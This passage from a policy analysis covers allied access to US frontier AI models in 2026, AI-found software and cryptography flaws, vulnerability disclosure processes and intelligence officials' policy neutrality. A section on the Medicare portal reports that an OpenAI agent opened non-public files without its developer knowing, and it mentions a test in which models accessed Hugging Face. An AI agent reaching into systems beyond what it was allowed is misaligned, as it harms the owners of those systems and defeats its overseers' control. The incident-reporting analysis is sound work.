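Allied leaders avoided blaming Washington. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "nobody's done anything wrong" but that countries would be wrong not to diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate said only that it remained committed to its long cooperation with the American government.

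City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that Downing Street had lobbied for an exemption, and cited a source quoted in the Telegraph who gave the request "zero chance". American officials reportedly said that any reversal of the ban would more likely apply globally. The reversal did apply globally for Fable 5, but for Mythos 5 it applied to American organisations first.

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Three diplomatic sources said they discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" an exemption, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). In The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued for access on the grounds that allies already use each other's technology and their financial systems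 are interconnected.

The G7 leaders did not adopt the scheme. In their joint statement, they asked finance officials, regulators and cyber security experts to study how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. That study may be useful, but it would not give testers access to models.

Smaller partners had fewer options. In July a member of Singapore's parliament asked how the government would protect its access to frontier models from further American restrictions, and how far behind the frontier the country could tolerate falling. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), began its answer by saying that these models were helpful for "specific use cases", including advanced research.

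### The same result without an order

On 1 September, two months after Commerce lifted its controls, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved Glasswing partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported, citing the Financial Times, that the company had declined to submit the model to the British institute before release, although it had given access to similar American organisations.

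This matters more for the long term than the June shutdown. A government can protest against another government's order and wait for it to be withdrawn. But the British institute has no legal power to demand a model, so a company can end the institute's early access by not offering it the next version. It is unclear from the reports whether anyone in Washington had asked Anthropic to hold back.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called the decision "just the start of what is to come", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that no British strategy should rely on the UK testing institute beyond the next two years. One missed model is weak evidence for such a broad prediction. The testing institute was still publishing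 results on OpenAI's latest models in December, so it had not lost access to all frontier models.

### The Medicare portal

Allies also sometimes don't share information because no one in government has it yet. In June 2026 an agent built by OpenAI opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

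OpenAI therefore notified Australia between 10 and 40 days after it found out, depending on when in August that was. The notice came at least ten weeks after the intrusion, but OpenAI could not have warned anyone during the first part of that time because it did not know what its agent had done.

On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published a notice about a similar case, the OpenAI test in which models had accessed Hugging Face. By then an agent had entered the Medicare portal, but OpenAI did not yet know. The notice therefore does not show that the ASD knew about the Australian incident and did not disclose it.

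The known dates do not show which Australian agency heard first, when the ASD learned of the incident, or whether OpenAI told an American agency before it told the Australian government. The government had known about the incident for almost seven weeks when the ASD released its annual threat report on 27 October. The report discussed the unintended actions of AI agents.

On the known facts, the delay came from a company, which at first did not detect the intrusion and then took days or weeks to report it. Allied sharing would have failed if an American agency had known in August and not told Australia, but nothing made public so far appears to show that.

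The voluntary American practices of October, under which companies report incidents to CAISI and the NSA, address only part of this problem. A foreign government that is the victim would still depend on the company to contact it or on an American agency to pass on the report. A simple addition would be for the company to tell the affected country's cyber security agency at the same time.

### Secrecy, contracts and dependence

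Sharing a report on a frontier model would take longer if an agency added classified material to it, because the material's originator would then have to approve any further sharing. The threshold in the American testing order is also classified, so a foreign tester without access to it cannot check whether a British result would put a model above or below it.

Commercial confidentiality limits the sharing of even unclassified information. A developer that submits an unreleased model for testing reveals its plans and weaknesses, so it will want to know who sees the results. In January 2026, the British government was asked which companies had given the AI Security Institute early access. It replied that it "does not give a running commentary" on the models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An ally is unlikely to get the full results without the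 developer's permission if Parliament cannot get a list of models.

"Access" can also mean different things. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that testers and developers have no common understanding of what counts as adequate access. The EU's code of practice for AI developers requires "appropriate" access without defining it. One institute may have a month to test a version with the safeguards off, while another has a week to test the ordinary product. That difference alone can lead to different scores.

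The EU has a stronger legal position than Britain because its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office request information and evaluate general-purpose models. RUSI found that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. Legal powers let a tester compel some cooperation but may reduce what developers offer voluntarily. The British institute's lack of powers helped it build good relations but also left it with no remedy in September.

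Countries could avoid much of this by building their own models. The British government says it is investing £1.6 billion in AI, including £1.1 billion for hardware. The minister told the Lords that the aim was to influence key parts of the supply chain, rather than simply to control models. That may give Britain something to bargain with in future, but it will not replace Mythos for an agency that needs to test a network next month.

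### Staff losses and a law that keeps expiring

Some limits come from inside the American government. CISA shrank from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 at the end. Foreign agencies notice such losses when an experienced contact leaves and nobody takes over the relationship. A smaller agency also has fewer people to check a report about an AI system and decide which allies need it.

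CISA still signed joint documents on AI in May, June and October 2026. But these publications are a poor measure of what the agency can still do in a crisis, because a handful of people can review a document over several weeks, while helping victims and answering foreign partners during a fast-moving attack takes many more.

American companies also share less readily when they fear being sued for it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits and competition claims when they share technical information about cyber threats in the ways it specifies. It also exempts what they give the government from public records requests. The Act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026, and later extended it to 30 September 2026. It will cover sharing after that date only if Congress extends it again.

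A lapse in the Act does not make sharing illegal, but it gives company lawyers a reason to review each disclosure first, which can take longer than the attack. This affects allies too, because CISA cannot pass on a warning that a company has not sent. The Act would probably cover a software flaw that a model had found but is less likely to cover the model's overall test results, so renewing it would solve only part of the problem.

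### Security against early access

The case for restricting access is strongest for a model that can find and exploit flaws better than almost any human expert. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ only in their safeguards, so a good enough way to bypass those safeguards would give the public the more dangerous version. In his letter, Lutnick expressed concern about intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). An official who hears of a bypass may reasonably want to stop access before investigating.

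This concern gained some support in September, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA alleged that Moonshot had taken significant data from Fable 5. But Chinese companies allegedly used disguised accounts, which a rule about nationality would catch only if the provider could identify who was behind them. The order protected against such users in June mainly because Anthropic turned everything off.

These arguments are much weaker for allied agencies. There are few such agencies, they are easy to identify, and they already protect American secrets. If they use a model through the developer's own service, its weights stay on the developer's computers. Each extra user still adds some risk of a leak or a stolen password, but the United States accepts that risk every day when it shares intercepted communications with allies.

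The 26 June exemption makes the exclusion harder to defend. It let an Australian engineer at an approved American company use Mythos 5, but not the Australian government's cyber defenders. Commerce chose to exempt some foreign nationals by employer, and it could have added named allied agencies to the same letter. The government may have had secret reasons for leaving them out, but it has not said so.

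Allies want early access partly to protect themselves, since British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones. Their access also benefits the United States. The British institute was among the testers that examined Fable 5's safeguards before release, and Chatham House argues that excluding foreign institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. A second team can also catch the first team's mistakes, which is especially useful when the American benchmark is secret.

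Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the restriction undermined the administration's own plan to export American AI. RUSI expects some countries to turn instead to open-weight models, which a government can keep using once it has downloaded them, whatever Washington or Beijing decides. It notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on one from Alibaba.

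On the public evidence, it was reasonable to limit Mythos 5 to vetted users, but not to exclude allied agencies that had already tested it or been offered the chance to. The University of Surrey proposes that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. Such an agreement could have exempted the British institute and the ASD in June. It would not have helped in September unless it also bound Anthropic, and the American testing programme lets companies refuse early access even to their own government.

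## How a confidential finding becomes a public warning

An agency that learns of a serious weakness in widely used technology has to decide whom to tell. It can keep the weakness secret, or it can tell the product's maker, selected operators such as banks and telephone networks, or the public. The choice is hardest for signals intelligence agencies, because a weakness that endangers their own country's computers may also let them into a rival's.

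Keeping a flaw secret is useful to an agency only until someone else finds it or steals the tool that exploits it. The NSA used a hacking tool called EternalBlue for years to exploit a flaw in Windows, and told Microsoft only when it feared that someone had taken the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to spread around the world, including to British hospitals.

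The NSA handled another Windows flaw differently in January 2020. The flaw let an attacker forge some of the certificates that prove where a program or website comes from. The NSA told Microsoft about it and published its own advisory on the day Microsoft released the fix. Researchers demonstrated working attacks within about two days, so even a well-timed and precise warning gave slow organisations little time to install the fix.

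Telling selected operators about a finding protects the most important systems first. But each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and everyone outside the group stays exposed without knowing it.

### The American and British equities processes

Governments call the competing interests in a flaw "equities". The White House published the charter of the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process in November 2017. It sets out these steps:

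1. An agency that obtains a new flaw, not yet publicly known, submits it to the NSA, which runs the secretariat. The agency recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The NSA notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. If they object, specialists from both sides have seven business days to look for a compromise.
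4. A review board from ten departments and agencies, including the CIA, Commerce, Homeland Security and the Treasury, decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote.
5. An agency that disagrees can take the matter to the National Security Council.
6. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the vendor within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it looks at the decision again every year.

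The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how useful the flaw is for intelligence, and what would happen to American companies and alliances if it became public that the government knew about it. It can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

In November 2018, GCHQ published an outline of the British process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw. Its starting position is that disclosure is usually best. A technical panel of specialists from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, first reviews each flaw. If the panel does not agree to release it, the case goes to an Equity Board, usually chaired by someone from the NCSC. The board considers whether anyone can fix the flaw, how much the agencies need it, and how much damage an attacker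 could do with it. The NCSC's chief executive oversees the system and can refer exceptional cases to GCHQ's director and the foreign secretary. At least once a year, GCHQ reviews the flaws it has not disclosed.

The British design gives the defensive side of GCHQ more formal power than the American charter gives CISA, whose parent department has one vote among ten. Neither government lets outsiders see individual decisions, so it is hard to tell whether the British design leads to more disclosure.

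Both processes have exceptions that matter for AI. Under the American charter, an agreement with a private company or foreign partner can restrict what the government does with a flaw, so an AI company could share a finding on condition that officials do not pass it on. Britain exempts flaws that an ally has already put through a similar process.

The number of flaws is a bigger problem. The US government reported disclosing 39 through its process in fiscal year 2023, while Claude Mythos Preview found thousands. A board that normally meets once a month cannot debate each one, and it has little reason to when the company that found them is already telling the vendors.

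### The Treasury clearinghouse

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 placed a clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI under the Treasury Department. A clearinghouse generally collects reports from many finders, removes duplicates and passes each report to someone who can fix the flaw. The Treasury clearinghouse is therefore meant to do a different job from the equities process, in which the government decides whether to disclose a flaw.

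The Treasury is an unusual choice, since CISA already coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. But the Treasury knows the banks, which are among the most attractive targets. A company might also prefer to give it a sensitive report because, unlike the NSA, it does not break into foreign networks. The Treasury would need technical help to check thousands of findings, however, and much of the government's expertise is at the NSA and CISA.

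Much less is known about how the clearinghouse operates than about the rules of the equities processes. The most important unknowns are whether the NSA sees a flaw before the vendor does and whether it may ask for a delay. If so, companies could be giving an intelligence agency new ways to break into computers while believing they were only helping to fix flaws.

It is also unclear whether the clearinghouse played any part in December's cryptography warnings. The Paypers' detailed summary of the agencies' joint statement does not mention the clearinghouse. A system designed around software flaws is also poorly suited to handling a weakness in the mathematics behind encryption, because thousands of companies use the same mathematics and no single vendor can repair it.

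### What Anthropic published on 30 November

Most websites, banks and messaging services have long relied on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography to agree on secret keys and to prove who they are. Both are called asymmetric because they use a public key and a private key. A large enough quantum computer could break them. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with methods designed to withstand such a computer. Many of these methods use lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

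On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published theoretical papers on lattices. An unreleased Claude model had found a new quantum algorithm relevant to two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* explains that the algorithm is "asymptotically" faster than earlier ones, which means it is faster only for keys much larger than any in use. At current key sizes it is far slower than existing attacks.

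Anthropic had shown the work to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of cryptographers. They concluded that the attack falls far short of compromising the standards and would need quantum computation on a "galactic" scale. Some found the result informative. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said that "unstructured" lattice designs, which lack the regularity that makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient, now looked more secure by comparison.

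Anthropic could be precise because nobody can use the attack. Publication let other experts quickly check the attack and correct the claim that AI had broken everyday encryption. But rumours had circulated before the papers appeared, and Elon Musk had repeated one that AI had cracked RSA-2048, a common form of RSA encryption. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne criticised Anthropic for letting the speculation build.

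### The findings that nobody has published

The NSA's warning two days later was about something else, according to the American official quoted by the Wall Street Journal. Reuters could not establish a link between the warning and Anthropic's papers. But many readers assumed there was one, and some trade publications reported the warning as a response to the papers.

Other evidence now supports the official's account. The Financial Times also reported that the discovery was different from the one Anthropic published, according to heise online's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. It quoted Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He too said there was no immediate danger. heise online calls his remarks independent confirmation, but Britain and the United States share this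 kind of information by default, so he may have relied on the NSA's analysis.

The NSA's own advice also suggests that it had not learned of a practical attack on lattice methods. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), noticed that the agency still recommended its existing set of post-quantum algorithms, which includes lattice methods. It would be strange for the agency to push the owners of secret networks towards methods it had just learned were vulnerable. Carter speculated that an AI company might have found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve the problems behind RSA or elliptic curves.

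The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to ASPI's *The NSA sounds the alarm on encryption* (2026). heise online says the request came before the rumours began. If so, the NSA knew about the problem for some time before it warned the public. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) noted that neither the agency nor the companies had officially confirmed the request.

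This case, as reported, also differs from an ordinary equities decision because the agency did not find the weakness and could not keep it secret by itself. It needed cooperation from companies whose mathematicians like to publish their work. The Treasury, CISA and the other members of the equities board may have had a role in the decision, but nobody has said whether the board considered the findings.

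A pause could protect the public by reducing the number of people and computers a thief could steal the method from. It could also preserve an advantage for the NSA, which has years of foreign communications it may not have been able to read. The agency's public call to abandon the old algorithms suggests that defence mattered a great deal, since every successful upgrade also protects traffic the NSA might want to intercept. But the NSA could still use the discovery in the meantime.

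### Two statements on one day

The NSA's own warning of 2 December differs in more than tone from the calmer statement it signed that day with CISA and the National Cyber Director.

| | NSA warning | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems | Industry and government generally, including finance, energy, communications and health care |
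| Danger considered | AI discoveries together with quantum computers | Recent advances in AI |
| Judgement | "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography |
| Request | Move to post-quantum cryptography faster, starting immediately, with a technical checklist | Speed up upgrades, with no dates or technical requirements |

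The two assessments are compatible, partly because the joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. There could still be an immediate threat to a few systems, or a widespread one some years from now. The NSA's judgement also covered quantum computers, while the other assessment covered only AI.

Most of the remaining difference comes from the audiences. Some of the information in national security systems must stay secret for decades. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a test for whether it will. Let *x* be the number of years the information must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to replace the old encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone can break it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, an adversary who is recording the traffic will be able to read some of it while it must still be secret.

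If an informant's identity must stay secret for 30 years and an agency needs five years to upgrade its encryption, the old encryption must stay unbroken for 35 years. The encryption protecting a bank's login code, which expires in a minute, must stay unbroken only until the bank finishes upgrading. A discovery that shortens *z* from 40 years to 20 is therefore an emergency for the intelligence agency but not for the bank.

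Equipment is another reason to hurry. Many devices check a digital signature before accepting an update to their firmware, the software built into them, and an attacker who can forge that signature can install hostile software. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA told buyers to give this signature check priority because it may be impossible to change after purchase. A rule already due to take effect on 1 January 2027 will require new national security equipment to support quantum-resistant algorithms.

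The wording still caused confusion, which the NSA could have avoided by explaining in one sentence why its customers faced a greater danger than the general public.

Press reports differed even on the deadlines. The joint statement builds on Executive Order 14412, a cryptography order that President Trump signed in June. The Free Press Journal reported that the order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Engadget reported that agencies have until 2035, with earlier dates for their most important systems.

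### How allies and companies responded

Australia's warning was more specific than the American ones. Tin Tức's *Australia đẩy mạnh 'lá chắn' chống AI* reports that on 2 December the Australian Signals Directorate alerted government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and large companies. The agency said the most advanced AI models could already find weaknesses in some traditional asymmetric algorithms. That description fits RSA and elliptic curves, but not the lattice methods in Anthropic's papers. The agency asked organisations to upgrade faster than they had planned.

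Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the next day that Australia was working with its Five Eyes partners on the issue. The dates suggest that the agencies had coordinated in advance. Sydney is 16 hours ahead of Washington in December, so it was 8 a.m. in Washington when 2 December ended in Sydney. Unless the news report used the American date, Australian organisations heard before most Americans had started work.

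Britain kept its timetable. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said the American advisory reinforced existing advice that organisations with valuable data or critical systems should finish their most urgent upgrades by 1 January 2031. He recommended "a measured approach" for most users. His caution is sensible, because a rushed change is more likely to break a hospital's systems than a theoretical attack is. But as a result, two close allies, presumably with similar information, gave the public different ideas of how much had changed.

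Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Apple, said they "strongly support" the American guidance. At least some had received private briefings, but Sabah reports that companies asked the government for more detail, so even the selected operators may have had incomplete information.

Cloudflare responded with a change outsiders can check, moving its target for finishing the transition to post-quantum encryption from 2029 to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. This encryption already protected 73 per cent of the browser connections people made through its network, but only 18 per cent of origin servers, the machines that hold the websites behind Cloudflare, supported it. Data from an up-to-date browser may therefore still travel from Cloudflare to the origin server under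 older encryption.

Cryptographers mostly told organisations to continue the transition. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, pointed out that abandoning it would leave them with RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommended hybrid schemes that combine several methods. An attacker has to break every method in a well-designed hybrid, so it is a good choice for organisations that do not know which method the NSA is worried about.

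Nicholas DiCola of the security company Zero Networks thought the rumour about RSA-2048 had prompted the warning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Whitehouse confirmed that there was a real discovery, but DiCola could not have known about the discovery from the NSA's text.

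### Vague warnings and precise ones

A vague warning is normally of little use, because a company cannot fix a flaw without knowing what it is. Cryptography is an exception because post-quantum replacements for RSA and elliptic curves already exist, and an organisation should install them whichever of the old algorithms is weak. The NSA could therefore recommend the replacements without revealing the flaw.

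A precise warning would have endangered the same systems. No company can fix RSA everywhere with a single update, and many organisations will need years to find every place they use it. If the method works on ordinary computers, publishing it now could let attackers use it during those years. CBS News also pointed out that such a method could be stolen from an AI company, so secrecy protects the public only as well as the companies protect their own computers.

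Unexplained advice about cryptography can turn out to be right. In the 1970s IBM designed part of DES, an American encryption standard, to resist a method of attack that outsiders did not know about. IBM and the NSA kept the reason for the design secret, and some researchers suspected that the agency had planted a weakness. The public did not learn the reason for almost two decades. Academics published the method around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that the designers had known about it.

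When a warning is vague, readers cannot tell whether it is sound or exaggerated, and they guess at the missing details, as cryptocurrency traders did in December. An organisation with limited money cannot judge whether to postpone other security work, and if nothing visible happens for three years, it may ignore the next warning.

Google used another approach in the spring of 2026, when it had found a better quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography but did not want to reveal it. It published a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that let specialists check that Google had the algorithm without seeing it (Cloudflare, 2026). The proof helped persuade Cloudflare to bring its own deadline forward to 2029.

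The AI companies might also be able to prove their undisclosed findings. A proof would expose exaggeration, but attackers would also learn from it exactly what is possible, and a solution is easier to find once they know it exists. That risk is greater when an attacker can use thousands of AI agents to work on the problem.

A less risky improvement would be for the NSA to copy the Australian wording and identify the type of algorithm affected. It could also say whether the attack needs a quantum computer, and ask several cryptographers with security clearances to publicly confirm that they have checked the attack. Attackers would learn little more than they can already infer from the Australian alert.

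The finding may not stay secret in any case. The NSA said that more than one AI company had disclosed discoveries. If two of them found the same weakness independently, a third could find it too, including one outside the United States that has no reason to report it to the NSA.

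## What agencies may and may not say about AI policy

Under a norm called policy neutrality, intelligence officers inform decisions without arguing for a particular policy. In December, for example, the NSA told organisations to replace old encryption sooner, but it was up to Congress and the president to decide whether the law should restrict the AI companies that had found the weakness in it. Cyber security agencies follow a looser version of the norm because their job is to give advice.

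### Four kinds of statement

An agency can do four different things when it speaks about AI, and the rules treat each differently.

| Act | Invented example | Who normally does it |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a threat | "Criminals will probably use AI agents against hospitals within a year" | Intelligence and cyber security agencies |
| Advising on defence | "Hospitals should disconnect systems that do not need the internet" | Cyber security agencies |
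| Supporting the government's policy | "Voluntary testing of AI models is the right approach" | Ministers, political appointees and sometimes agency heads |
| Campaigning for a different policy | "Congress should make testing compulsory", after the president has ruled it out | Legislators, campaigners and former officials |

The boundaries are less clear in practice than in the table. If an agency reports that companies have kept their most dangerous models out of voluntary tests, it is stating a fact, but many readers would take it as an argument for compulsory tests. Leaving the finding out to avoid seeming political would also affect the debate. A reasonable check is whether the agency would have reported the opposite finding just as readily.

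### American rules on analysis, lobbying and secrecy

The main rule for American analysts is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which bars them from shaping their assessments for "advocacy of a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint". Congress put a similar standard into law in 2004, when it called for national intelligence that is objective and independent of political considerations.

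Analysts may discuss the consequences of a policy. They can write that a ban on chip sales would probably delay a Chinese developer by a year, or explain how the developer might get round it. They should not write that the president ought to impose the ban.

The directive covers analysis, so it does not clearly apply when the Director of National Intelligence gives a television interview. The director is the president's main adviser on intelligence, but also a political appointee whom the president can dismiss.

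Other rules limit campaigning by any federal agency. A 1919 law restricts lobbying with public money, though the Justice Department reads it narrowly. In a 1989 opinion, the department concluded that the law mainly forbids large campaigns asking the public to pressure Congress, and suggested a spending threshold of about $50,000. Officials may still testify, make speeches and defend the administration's proposals.

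Congress also uses its spending laws to forbid "publicity or propaganda" that it has not authorised. In 2015 its audit office found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken this rule while promoting a water regulation. The agency had arranged for supporters to post its message on social media without making clear to readers who wrote it. It had also linked to pages that urged people to contact Congress, which broke a separate ban on lobbying.

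Routine White House review probably keeps more officials quiet than either of these laws. Most agencies must clear draft bills and prepared testimony with the White House budget office before sending them to Congress, and the office checks that they fit the president's programme. An agency head who favours licences for frontier models therefore cannot simply ask Congress for them if the president is opposed.

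Secrecy rules still apply after officials leave. People with access to secrets sign lifelong nondisclosure agreements, and former CIA officers must submit manuscripts on intelligence subjects for review before they publish. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take former CIA officer Frank Snepp's earnings from a book he had published without this review. The government did not claim that the book contained secrets. The CIA's reviewers are supposed to remove only classified information from a former officer's work, so they cannot properly block an argument for AI regulation. For serving staff, they can also refuse writing that would interfere with the agency's work.

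### Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand

The British Civil Service Code requires officials to base their advice on evidence, to serve governments of any party equally well, and not to frustrate a policy once ministers have decided on it. It applies directly to staff at the AI Security Institute, which is part of an ordinary government department. The 2010 act that gives the code its legal basis excludes GCHQ, MI5 and MI6, although the government generally expects the same conduct from their staff.

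The Intelligence Services Act 1994 sets out GCHQ's functions, which include giving advice on cryptography and on protecting information. GCHQ has been able to give this advice to the general public since Parliament amended the act in 2016. Its director must ensure that GCHQ does nothing to further the interests of any British political party. Campaigning for new laws is not one of GCHQ's functions under the act, but the act does not stop the head of the NCSC from explaining why a government bill would improve security.

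The Official Secrets Act 1989 is stricter than the American rules. Serving and former members of the intelligence agencies commit an offence if they disclose, without authority, any information about intelligence that they gained in the job. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the disclosure did any damage.

| Country | Rule on neutrality | Legal basis for security advice |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | The prime minister may not dictate the conclusions of the Office of National Intelligence. The domestic security service must stay free of irrelevant influences. | Intelligence Services Act 2001, for the Australian Signals Directorate |
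| Canada | A federal code requires public servants to be non-partisan and to carry out lawful decisions loyally. | Communications Security Establishment Act 2019 |
| New Zealand | The intelligence agencies may not act to help or harm a political party. The department that houses the National Assessments Bureau must make its assessments independently. | Intelligence and Security Act 2017, for the GCSB |

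In all five countries, agencies are freer to describe a threat or recommend a defence than to oppose their own government. The rules on supporting government policy are looser than those on opposing it, which affects how readers should interpret officials' remarks about AI.

### Why the norm exists

In 2002 and 2003, the American, British and Australian governments used intelligence to argue that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. The official reviews that followed make this the best-documented case of what can go wrong when governments use intelligence to support a political argument.

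Most of the reviews blamed analysts more than politicians. The US Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in July 2004 that the underlying reporting did not support most of the main judgements in the American estimate of October 2002. It found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change them. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reached the same view in 2005, but added that analysts had worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism. An Australian inquiry by Philip Flood also found no evidence of politicised assessments.

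Lord Butler's British review, also from July 2004, better explains why agencies should stay out of advocacy. The government wanted a document to support its Iraq policy, and in September 2002 it published a dossier with the authority of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior British body for intelligence assessments. Butler concluded that publishing it with the committee's authority had placed more reliance on the intelligence than was justified. The dossier also left out the secret assessments' warnings about how thin the evidence was.

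These reviews are good evidence that agencies should not lend their names to political campaigns. They are weaker evidence that intelligence officials should never express a view on policy, because the analysis was already mistaken when politicians began to use it. Neutrality would not have corrected the analysis, but it would have made it easier for Parliament and the public to see how uncertain the analysts were.

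### When agencies did press for policy

Agencies have not always followed the norm. They have argued for years about encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. In October 2014, FBI director James Comey called on Congress to update a 1994 law so that newer communication services would have to be able to carry out wiretap orders. A year later, the Obama administration decided not to ask for such a law. Comey told senators about the decision but kept arguing publicly that encryption was a serious problem.

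In November 2014, Robert Hannigan, then director of GCHQ, criticised American technology companies in a newspaper article. Four years later, two senior officials, Ian Levy of the NCSC and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, proposed that a messaging company could secretly add an investigator to an encrypted conversation. Critics called this the "ghost" proposal. It was a detailed policy option from the people who would benefit from it, though Levy and Robinson presented it as a contribution to a debate.

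Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's domestic security service, was more careful in a speech in April 2024. He said he was not asking for new laws or powers, but wanted technology companies to do more under the existing ones. That kept him within government policy, although it would have put much the same pressure on the companies as a call for new laws.

CISA's campaign for "secure by design" software went beyond ordinary advice to victims. In February 2023 CISA's director, Jen Easterly, argued in a speech that Congress should stop software makers from using contracts to escape liability for unsafe products. The White House published a strategy with a similar aim days later. CISA then asked companies to sign a voluntary pledge, and 68 had signed by May 2024.

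Easterly was therefore promoting a policy that the administration supported, while Comey had pressed for one that his administration declined to adopt. Both cases show that agency heads can speak about legislation without losing their jobs or breaking the law. They also suggest that agencies are most likely to speak when a policy affects their own work. The FBI and GCHQ wanted access that their officers would use, and CISA wanted fewer flaws in the products it had to help people defend.

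Regulation of frontier AI could give the NSA earlier warning of dangerous models, but it could also slow the supply of tools that the NSA wants for itself. An agency with such mixed interests has less reason to campaign. The leaders who signed the Five Eyes statement in June 2026 asked little of AI developers, but Easterly's example shows that asking for more would not have been entirely new.

### Jay Clayton's two posts

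Jay Clayton tested the norm more directly in September, soon after he became Director of National Intelligence. In a CNBC interview, he argued against pausing AI development because other countries were continuing. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he said, according to KUNR.

Clayton's argument combined a factual claim with a policy recommendation. His intelligence analysts could properly estimate how likely other countries would be to continue during an American pause. Whether the United States should pause is a policy question, because it also depends on how much danger people are willing to accept. Clayton made these remarks before President Trump gave him a formal policy role on 4 October.

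At his confirmation hearing in July, he had kept closer to the traditional role. WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) quotes him as calling AI a "game changer", both an opportunity and a threat. By October, he was telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). He did not give numbers comparing that risk with the risk of an AI system that its makers cannot control.

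The Super Intelligence Force is a policy body. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). One of its aims is to prevent "overregulation", according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Agence France-Presse in Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). An intelligence assessment should not start with a policy aim like that.

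There is still a serious case for giving one person both jobs. Much of the best information about foreign AI is secret, and as intelligence director Clayton can get it from 18 organisations without asking another department. He can also make sure they answer the questions the White House faces. A separate AI adviser might rely on whatever the companies said.

Clayton previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes companies disclose information to investors, and later served as a federal prosecutor in New York. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, found mostly positive opinions of him in Washington two weeks after his appointment.

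The main objection is that Clayton's stated view may influence the analysts who work for him. An analyst who concludes that China would probably join a verifiable pause, or that a loss of control is more likely than the public believes, would contradict the director. Analysts may soften their drafts without an order from Clayton. The Silberman–Robb commission described a similar environment, which discouraged doubt.

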